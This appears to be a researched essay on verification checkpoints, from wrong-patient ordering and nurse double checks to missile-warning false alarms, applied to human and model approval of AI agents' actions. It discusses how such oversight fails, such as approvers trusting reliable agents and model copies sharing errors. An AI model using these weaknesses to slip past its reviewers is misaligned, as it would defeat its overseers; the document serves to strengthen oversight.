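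*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with clinicians soon after they made this mistake. Interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the errors and clicks on a neighbouring name for 10.6%. Focus groups and surveys had suggested that most of these errors came from clicking on a neighbouring name.

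Wrong-patient orders are hard to count because they look like any other order. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) found them by searching for a pattern they called retract-and-reorder, in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. When the researchers checked 223 of these events, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Some of the others were coincidences, such as a clinician cancelling a duplicate order and then ordering the same thing for someone else.

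By this measure, clinicians at four hospitals placed an estimated 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. *Our Impact*, Columbia University's summary of the group's research, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and reports that one inpatient in 37 had an order meant for someone else. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine such orders a year at an average hospital.

The 76% is the share of flagged events that were real errors, not the share of real errors that were flagged. The measure counts only mistakes that clinicians notice and correct within minutes, and misses those that reach the patient. Spector and colleagues argue that both kinds of mistake have the same causes, so a check that prevents one should prevent the other. That is plausible, but a mix-up between two patients with similar names and illnesses may be harder both to notice afterwards and to prevent.

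### Confirming the patient before ordering

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. A second group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. The third group couldn't open the order screen until they typed the patient's initials, sex and age.

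The single click cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% interval 2% to 28%). Typing the details cut them by 40% (29% to 50%), or 41% in Columbia University's summary. The effect on wrong-patient orders may have been larger, because about a quarter of the events were something else and an identity check presumably doesn't affect those. If so, typing the details prevented roughly half of the wrong-patient orders that the measure can detect.

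Each check was a separate checkpoint on a single belief and came before the clinician had entered an order. The trial compared these checks only with having no added check. No group typed the same details when signing, with the order in view, so the results can't show whether an early, separate check is better than a combined one. Columbia University says that US safety guidance, based on this trial, recommends entering a patient's initials "prior to signing an order". That wording would allow a check at the end of the ordering process, which the trial didn't test.

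Electronic records usually show the patient's name at the top of the screen, so the added checks probably worked mainly by making clinicians pay attention to it rather than by giving them new information. This partly avoids the usual problem with comparing one checkpoint and two, which is that the second also adds new facts. The trial still doesn't separate the effect of asking about the patient from the effect of asking early, because nobody asked the first group at all.

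Hospitals can ask early because every order depends on the same fact. For an agent, the closest equivalents are facts that affect almost everything it does in a session, such as which folder it is working in or whether its database is the live one. An overseer could confirm those before the agent proposes anything. The owner of job abc123 matters to only one command, so an early check would be unlikely to cover it.

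Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a similar check in five emergency departments. A box asking clinicians to confirm the patient's identity appeared at the start of every ordering session, and they couldn't dismiss it for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. The fall remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group.

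Two years later the rate was still 24.8% lower than before. The prompt kept most of its effect even though it appeared frequently, whereas people who approve an agent's commands seem to become less careful within a single session. However, the study wasn't randomized, and other changes over the two years may have helped lower the rate.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a smaller project at a hospital in the Bronx that made clinicians enter the patient's initials and year of birth. During an eight-week pilot, events in the emergency department fell 35%, from 6.125 to 4 a week. The pilot recorded about 32 events in total and had no randomized comparison. The department's share of events across the health system also fell, from 37% to 19%. If both figures are right, events elsewhere in the system rose by roughly 60%, which suggests that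 the counts vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the check.

### Photographs, names and open records

Some hospitals have tried to correct the doctor's belief without adding a checkpoint. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2.6 million orders at an emergency department in Boston that had begun photographing patients at registration. The photograph appeared at the top of the record and required no action from clinicians. Retract-and-reorder events occurred 133 times per 100,000 orders when the record had a photograph and 186 times when it didn't. After adjustment for patient, clinician and shift differences, the odds of such an event were 43% lower with a photograph.

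*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference, 40%, among children in hospital. Both results are about as large as the effect of typing in the patient's details, but neither study assigned photographs at random. In Boston, staff were less likely to have photographed the sickest patients. The researchers adjusted for how urgent each case was, but patients with and without photographs may have differed in other ways.

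Columbia University has completed a randomized trial that addresses the use of a separate checkpoint more directly. Its registration, *Evaluating the impact of patient photographs for preventing wrong patient errors*, lists three conditions: a photograph at the top of the record, a photograph inside a verification alert, and both together. The first shows clinicians the evidence while they work, and the second makes them stop to look at it. Comparing these two conditions would come close to testing one checkpoint against two with the same information, although the alert also adds an explicit question.

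Another approach is to make the evidence harder to misread. Newborns often have no first name, so an intensive care unit might have a Babygirl Jackson and a Babygirl Johnson. Columbia University describes a unit that began using the mother's first name instead, so these became Wendysgirl Jackson and Brendagirl Johnson. The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36% in a before-and-after comparison. Similarly, including the owner's name in every job name on a cluster might prevent an agent from picking the wrong job, without any checkpoint.

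Limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time did not measurably reduce wrong-patient orders. In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), researchers randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to work with one record open or up to four. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions in the one-record group and 88.0 in the four-record group, a difference that chance could easily explain. US guidance had recommended the one-record limit based on expert opinion.

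The trial was a weak test of limiting open records, because clinicians who could open four had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions. The limit might also fail because a doctor who closes Mr Jones's record to answer a question about Mr Smith can still forget to switch back. Restricting the number of records changes how the doctor works, but it doesn't check whose record the doctor believes is open.

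### Checks at each stage of a visit

Even when the clinician has the right patient, a mistake in taking the history, choosing tests or reaching a diagnosis can make the wrong treatment look right. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool that checks each of these stages as the clinician completes it.

The tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o when researchers studied it. It reads the record whenever the clinician finishes one of five sections: the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medications. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

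The tool gives feedback on the findings and the diagnosis before it receives the prescription, so the sequence resembles a series of perception checks followed by a check of the action. Michigan Public (2026) reports on an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound, a sign of a possible defect. Njeri, the clinical officer who heard it, credits the tool and says she would have missed it "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect. In a case like this, the useful check comes well before anyone proposes a treatment.

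*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who didn't, across nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide most of Penda's care. The table gives separate results for diagnosis and treatment, with 95% intervals.

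| Study | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, first month | 6.4% fewer errors (17.1% fewer to 5.6% more) | 4.3% fewer errors (11.1% fewer to 3.0% more) |
| Korom and colleagues, main period | 16.0% fewer errors (6.9% to 24.2%) | 12.7% fewer errors (6.8% to 18.3%) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36) | Odds of a better rating 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34) |

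The published effects in the first study imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits conducted without the tool and a treatment error in about 57%. At least 22% of visits must have had a treatment error but no diagnostic error, which is nearly two in five of the visits with a treatment error. Some of these treatment errors probably followed from an incomplete history. Others, such as forgetting to tell the patient when to come back, are closer to wrong-action errors, and confirming the diagnosis wouldn't have prevented them. Penda's experience supports checking both the clinician's understanding of the case and the plan, but neither study tests whether these need separate checks, because no group received the same advice all at once at the end of the visit.

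The ratings have weaknesses. The physicians saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts fuller notes can improve the ratings without changing the care. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether it contained a diagnostic or treatment error. OpenAI funded the first study and took part in its analysis, but had no such role in the second.

Better notes didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. In the randomized trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.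 They had designed the trial to detect whether the tool halved the failure rate, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

The tool also had no clear effect on whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly. A checkpoint can reduce the errors that reviewers find in written records without much effect on harm, either because many of the errors are harmless or because people don't change what they do.

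### Alerts that clinicians override

A clinician who acknowledges a red pop-up and changes nothing has overridden it. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the tool's last response on at least one stage was still red. They could calculate the same share for clinicians without the tool because the software ran silently during their visits.

At the start, the share left in red was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Clinicians who had to acknowledge every red alert were resolving hardly more of the problems than clinicians who never saw one. Penda then made the tool respond faster, coached its staff, and showed each clinician how their share compared with their colleagues'. The share left in red fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for those without it. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts didn't improve. Penda made the three changes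 at around the same time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red for at least one stage fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, and hardly changed among the others. Those with the tool may have made fewer mistakes, or learned what to write to avoid a pop-up.

An override can be justified. In the randomized trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged that 214 of the 232 refusals and 487 of the 573 decisions to follow only part of the advice were unjustified.

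Those judgments may be too harsh. The panel members hadn't met the patient, and they were rating the tool's advice as well as the clinician's response to it, so theirs was a primed check. In the earlier study, the physicians rated visits without knowing about the tool. They found no significant treatment error in about 32% of the visits where the tool's final treatment verdict was red, and no significant diagnostic error in 54% of those where its final diagnosis verdict was red. Clinicians who resolved every red alert would therefore have changed some sound decisions.

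The tool also missed many problems. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where its final verdict on treatment was green. A green verdict means only that the tool found nothing wrong, and a clinician who takes it as approval may stop looking for errors.

### What makes a clinical check work

The trial by Adelman and colleagues is the best evidence that a check should require an answer, not just agreement. A doctor can click "yes" without knowing anything about the patient, but has to recall or look up the patient's initials and age to type them. The Joint Commission, an American hospital accreditor, recommends this kind of active confirmation in its guide *People, processes, health IT and accurate patient identification*.

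According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, typing the details took 6.6 seconds in that trial, and some of the benefit may have come from the pause rather than from recall. A doctor can also copy the initials from the top of the screen without thinking about whose they are. The equivalent check for an agent would have the user type the name of the job they want cancelled before seeing which one the agent picked, since they might otherwise copy the agent's choice.

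Penda's developers first considered running the tool only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Other clinicians wrote up their prescriptions after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late to use. Penda therefore moved the checks to the end of each section of the record and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. This experience comes from product development, not a controlled comparison, but it gives a practical reason to check a belief before somebody commits to acting on it.

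Keeping alerts rare matters most when they interrupt clinicians. In early tests, Penda's tool raised red alerts whenever a clinician left out parts of the patient's history. The omissions were often real, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. It chose to catch fewer minor omissions so that clinicians would keep reading the alerts about serious ones. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, still triggered a red alert because clinicians can't safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them.

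The emergency-department study complicates this advice, since its identity check appeared at every ordering session and still worked two years later. A question about one fact the doctor already knows may stay effective longer than a warning the doctor has to read and evaluate. Neither study varied how often the check appeared, so this is only a guess.

Even a short check adds up when clinicians repeat it all day. Those in the emergency departments looked at the identity box for an average of 4.2 seconds. Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or nearly 1,300 boxes. Spread across the staff, the delay was about two minutes per shift. That is worthwhile if it keeps a dangerous drug from reaching the wrong patient, but hardly worthwhile if it only prevents a duplicate blood test. Photographs took none of the clinicians'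 time, and the Boston hospital spent less than $1,600 on the equipment to take them.

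## What a second person adds

A doctor who types in a patient's initials before ordering a drug is checking their own belief. Many hospitals also require a second nurse to check when a nurse gives a drug, particularly to a child. A company that runs AI agents could similarly require, for example, two people to approve every permanent deletion.

What the second person adds depends on which question they answer. Two engineers could both look up who owns job abc123, in case one misses a mistake. Or one could look up the owner while the other decides whether to delete the job. Suppose each engineer catches 70% of the errors they look for, neither influences the other, and mistakes about ownership are as common as bad decisions to delete. If both engineers check only ownership, they will stop 91% of the ownership errors (all but 30% of 30%) and none of the bad decisions, which is 45.5% of all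 errors. If they split the questions, they will stop 70% of each kind.

Under most two-person rules, both people do the same check. In a medication double check, each nurse goes through the same list, which includes the right drug and the right dose. Citibank's three approvers all passed the same payment. Studies of double checks therefore show what happens when a second person repeats a check, but provide little evidence about dividing the check between two people.

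### Double checks in a children's hospital

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021) describe a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know about the checks then compared the doses with the patients' medical records to find errors.

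The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked only 36 of these (1.0%) independently. For 3,296 (92.5%), the check was primed because one nurse shared information, such as a calculated dose, with the other. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none, so an auditor counting signatures would have concluded that nurses nearly always followed the rule.

Where the hospital required a double check, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with one as without (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). The interval is compatible with a worthwhile reduction, no effect or a small increase, partly because few doses went without a full check. Almost all the checks were primed, so the result provides almost no evidence about independent checks.

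Nurses chose to double-check another 416 doses when they didn't have to. The odds of an error on these were 0.71 times those for other doses with no required check (0.54 to 0.95). The second nurse may not have caused the difference. A nurse can ask for help only when a colleague is free, so voluntary checks may cluster in quiet periods, when nurses make fewer mistakes. Careful nurses may also ask more often. Some bias probably runs the other way, because nurses are likely to ask about doses that worry them. The researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could hardly adjust for how worried a nurse was about a dose.

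A voluntary check could work better than a required one. A nurse who asks a colleague "Does this dose look too high to you?" gives them a specific reason to look, whereas someone doing their tenth required check of the shift may sign without looking closely.

Earlier research doesn't settle what a second person adds. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

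Nurses skip or dilute the check mostly for practical reasons. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Double checks in the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A rule that needs a second person many times a day will tempt people to take easy shortcuts, such as telling a colleague the answer.

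### A trial of independent checks

A randomized trial published in March 2026 tested double checks that were meant to be independent. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 simulated sessions. Each pair prepared some sets of drugs with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers had planted errors in the sets.

| Nurses | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double check |
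|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Early-career (under five years) | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Overall, the second nurse cut the share of errors missed by about a third, from 33.7% to 22.3%. After adjustment, the catch rate improved by 11%, with an interval from 1% to 21%, so the true benefit could be very small.

Only the experienced nurses clearly did better in pairs. The early-career nurses seem to have done worse, but after adjustment the difference was only 2% and could easily be chance. There was stronger evidence that they tried less hard in pairs, since their catch rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a double check. Psychologists call this reduced effort on shared tasks social loafing. The experienced nurses also had more room to improve, because they caught fewer errors than the early-career nurses when checking alone.

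Independent checking added about five minutes to each set of drugs. The researchers concluded that it may be unsuitable as a universal rule and that better single checks might achieve more. That is reasonable for routine doses, but when a missed error could kill a child, a third fewer misses justifies the extra five minutes. The benefit may differ on a real ward, because the simulation contained more than one error for every two doses, and nurses who keep finding mistakes have good reason to stay alert.

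### Why two checks catch less than expected

If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed an error 0.337 × 0.337 = 11.4% of the time, and the pair would have caught 88.6%. The pair actually caught 77.7%, so the second nurse added about half the expected gain.

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have long had to allow for this. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. In the table, *k* is the chance that a checker misses an error when nobody else influences them. The second column gives the chance that the second checker misses an error the first has missed, and the last two columns apply the formulas to the nurses.

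| Dependence | Chance of a second miss | With *k* = 0.337 | Errors the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 33.7% | 88.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 37.0% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 66.3% |

The three middle formulas raise the second checker's miss rate above *k* by a fraction of the gap between *k* and 100%: 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume high dependence between successive checkers. For the nurses, that assumption predicts a catch rate of 77.5%, almost exactly the rate observed in the trial.

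The match is partly luck. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the percentages never had a documented technical basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The trial's result is also imprecise. If we treat the single-check rate as exact, the interval around 77.7% fits any dependence from about 30% to 70%.

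Nor does the match explain why the second nurse helped less than expected. At least three explanations produce the same numbers:

- **The second nurse sometimes copies the first.** If the second nurse repeats the first one's miss half the time and checks afresh the other half, the result is the formula for high dependence.
- **Some errors are hard for everyone.** If no nurse could see a fifth of the errors, and each caught 83% of the rest without influencing the other, one nurse would catch about 66% and two about 78%.
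- **Both nurses relax.** If working in a pair lowered each nurse's catch rate from 66.3% to 52.8%, two unrelated checks would again catch about 78%.

Hiding the first answer from the second person would help with copying, clearer labels or better information would help with the hard errors, and holding each person accountable would help with the loss of effort. The trial found signs of lost effort among early-career nurses, so that is probably part of the explanation, but the results don't show how large a part.

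Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from data on student operators running a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, each based on only one or two runs in which both actions failed. One operator performed both actions in each pair, so the figures don't apply directly to two nurses, but they are relevant to having one overseer handle both checkpoints. Dependence was higher when the two actions called for different mental activities, such as diagnosing a problem and then acting on it. Yang and Park suggest that these may be phases of a single task. If this preliminary result holds up, an overseer who gets the facts wrong at the first checkpoint is likely to carry the mistake into the second.

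### An inspection that checked nothing

Swain and Guttmann also describe a factory where dependence was complete. Written procedures told an assembler to call an inspector before tightening a part to a set torque (twisting force). The inspector was supposed to look up the correct value, then look over the assembler's shoulder as the wrench's meter approached it.

Instead the inspector, Joe, asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler told him and began to tighten, watching Joe rather than the meter, until Joe said it was fine. Joe's inspection was not an independent check, because he got the correct torque from the person he was checking. An analyst who assumed the inspection caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of a wrong setting by a factor of 10.

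When an agent asks to delete job abc123, the second engineer might ask the first whose job it is, hear "the user's" and click approve. The log would then show two approvals, even though at most one engineer had looked at the record.

Swain and Guttmann count no benefit from checkers beyond the second on a routine task, because later checkers expect to find nothing. They cite an experiment in an electronics factory, where experienced inspectors found 45% of the defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. After the sixth inspection, they found essentially nothing more.

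Choosing the right pair is also difficult. Swain and Guttmann expect people with similar training and status to make similar mistakes, which favours pairing people who differ in both. But Zhao, Liu and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. A junior engineer who sees that a manager has approved a deletion may hesitate too.

### Effort when someone else is checking

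Experiments on monitoring machines have found a similar loss of effort. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. Neither study measured effort, so loafing was only a possible explanation. Later studies of a simulated chemical plant measured effort by counting how often people verified the automation's decisions, and found that people verified less when they had a partner. In one study, the two partners together checked no more of the decisions than one person alone.

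In these experiments, both people worked at the same time. Two people approving an agent's action would more often do so one after the other. Cymek tested that arrangement with images like those from breast cancer screening, in which the targets were rare. In each of two experiments, about 20 people inspected the images alone and 40 worked in pairs.

In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and neither partner slacked off. The pairs spent more time, covered more of each image and found more targets than people working alone, but they raised more false alarms.

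In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, and the second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than the first. Seeing the marks may have let the second inspectors concentrate on doubtful areas, though they would have had less chance of noticing a target in an area the first had left unmarked.

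Hiding the first answer doesn't guarantee full effort. The nurses in the March 2026 trial were supposed to check independently, and some still did less. One possible reason is that they could see the colleague they were working with, while Cymek's inspectors didn't know their partners. The nurses may have had more reason to trust that somebody competent would catch a mistake.

Trust of this kind could be a particular problem with agents. Cymek describes an experiment in which people checked a document after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when that reviewer was less reliable. If a coding agent is nearly always right and a colleague has already approved its request, the second approver has two reasons to expect nothing wrong.

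A second reviewer can also add false stops. If either of two people can block an action, and each wrongly blocks 5% of sound actions for unrelated reasons, together they will wrongly block nearly 10% of them. The published summary of the nurse trial reports how often the nurses caught errors, but not how often they questioned a correct dose.

### Two people before anyone acts on an identification

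Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will soon require two people to check an AI system's belief about who someone is before anyone acts on it. The rule covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organization using such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless two or more people who are competent, trained and authorized to do so have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

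Suppose a stadium lawfully uses cameras to recognize people it has banned, and the system matches a visitor to someone on the list. Two trained staff members would each have to confirm the match before anyone turned the visitor away. Turning away a visitor who only resembles the banned person would be a false-belief error.

Article 14(5) requires two people to check the same identification before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require separate authorization for the action itself. Two people could correctly identify a banned visitor, and a guard could still respond with too much force.

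The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article doesn't say whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, or whether either person must form a view before seeing the system's match. If both start from a screen that shows the visitor's face beside one name and photograph, the system primes both checks, even if the two people never speak. The stadium could instead show each of them the camera image with several similar faces and ask which of them, if any, is the same person. Even then, requiring two checks may not make them independent. Nurses at the children's hospital nearly always did the required double check but almost never did it independently.

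The law allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Those exceptions could cover some of the cases where a false match does the most harm, such as arrests.

An amending law postponed the rule's start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Systems that reach the EU market before then need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

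### Two copies of one model

Human reviewers are slow, so a company might ask a second copy of an AI model to check what the first has approved. Even if the company prevents the copies from seeing each other's answers, they may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated when small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation was about 0.91 between the errors in two answers from the same model, and 0.59 when the answers came from different models. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly.

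A standard formula converts these correlations into a number of independent answers: the average of *n* answers, where each pair has correlation *r*, is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) of them. At a correlation of 0.91, two answers from one model are worth 1.05 independent answers, and 30 are worth only 1.10. Two answers from different models, which are less correlated, are worth about 1.26.

Larger models have shown a similar pattern in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

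Buying the second model from another company may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or a basic architecture. The experiment with small models showed no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. *Correlated Errors* also found more shared errors among more accurate models, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

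All three papers measured answers to questions, and the formula applies to averages. The correlations are good reason to doubt that two copies count as two checkers, but they don't directly give the rate at which both checkers allow the same bad action, which is what an approval system depends on.

Even a person and a model can miss the same things. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the human testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. At their overall catch rate, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

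A second checker may help more if it sees different evidence, such as the cluster's record of who owns the job, than if it gives another opinion on the same evidence. But the improvement would come from looking up the new evidence, which the first checker could have done itself.

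## How the first verdict reaches the second checkpoint

Suppose one engineer looks up who owns job abc123 and another decides whether to delete it. The second engineer hasn't seen the cluster's record, so the decision depends on what the first one passes on. Even an engineer who handles both checkpoints may have to rely on notes if the checkpoints are hours apart. A useful handover for the cancelled job would contain five things.

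| What to pass on | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact checked | "Job abc123 belongs to the user" | The second engineer assumes the first also checked for saved results |
| The evidence | The cluster's record, with the owner's name | A guess looks the same as a lookup |
| The time | Checked at 2:00 p.m. | A fact that has since changed still looks current |
| The verdict | True, false or unknown | An "unknown" passes for a "true" |
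| The verdict's effect | "False" blocks the deletion | The second engineer treats a veto as advice |

The safest rule is that a verdict of "false" stops the deletion, while "true" only sends it on to the second checkpoint. If the belief is false, the proposal rests on a mistake and the second engineer has nothing left to weigh. But a wrong "false" verdict can block a justified deletion, so the user needs a way to reopen the question with new evidence.

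A handover can fail because the verdict never arrives, because it is out of date, or because the second reviewer assumes it covers more than the first reviewer checked.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns. When it finds a possible gun, safety staff look at the image and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School who was waiting for a ride home after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

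- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06.** Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17.** The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- **7:23.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

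Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that police handcuffed Allen, who told a local television station that they had pointed a gun at him. The police found a bag of chips. Omnilert's maker attributed the mistake to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the state's inspector general for education attributed it to the position and movement of Allen's hand.

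The perception check was right and took about two minutes, but cancelling the alert only stopped the safety staff from calling the police. The principal had received the same alert "for awareness" and, not knowing it had been cancelled, started a separate chain of calls.

According to the inspector general's account, as reported by The Baltimore Banner, fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message and zoomed in on the image, which investigators found could make someone on a phone overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

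The report that reached the officers also left out the alert's uncertainty. Omnilert had flagged an object that might be a gun, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. If the caller had said this came from an unconfirmed Omnilert alert, the precinct would have had a reason to look up the alert's status.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone view them in the same app, and training staff more often. The school district told administrators to take concerns directly to senior officials. These changes make a cancellation easier to notice, but people still have to look for it. Requiring the police to check an alert's status before sending officers would be a stronger safeguard.

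A cancellation shouldn't block every call from the school, because a principal who sees a gun has new evidence. At Kenwood, though, the principal was acting on an alert that three people had already rejected.

Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to notify the police. So nearly every alert sent "for awareness" is a false alarm that its recipients might act on. The district could send these recipients only validated alerts, although that would delay their warning of a real shooting by a minute or two.

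### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The US missile-warning system also had people assess the evidence before deciding how to respond. Its hub was NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference to evaluate the data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, who could order steps to protect US forces. The third stage, a missile attack conference, was the only one that would bring in the President.

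Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written account to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Other command posts received some sensor data directly as well as NORAD's version, so officers there spotted contradictions within a minute. Brown wrote that officers had judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's all-clear at eight minutes.

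The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 began in the handover from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending messages that looked like attack warnings with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles on 3 June and then 200. NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual, because their data travelled by another route.

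The sensors and NORAD's analysis were right, but the message was wrong, and NORAD couldn't see what it was sending. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, explains that NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages and switched to test messages that didn't resemble an attack warning. An approval system for agents could similarly show the first reviewer exactly what the second will see.

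Under the staged process, a decision to retaliate had to wait for an assessment of the evidence, but precautions did not. In 1979 ten fighters and the President's emergency command plane took off, the plane without the President aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). On 3 June 1980, less than two minutes after the first false display, bomber crews received orders to start their engines. Waiting for certainty could have left the bombers on the ground in a real attack, and if the alarm was false, the crews could switch the engines off.

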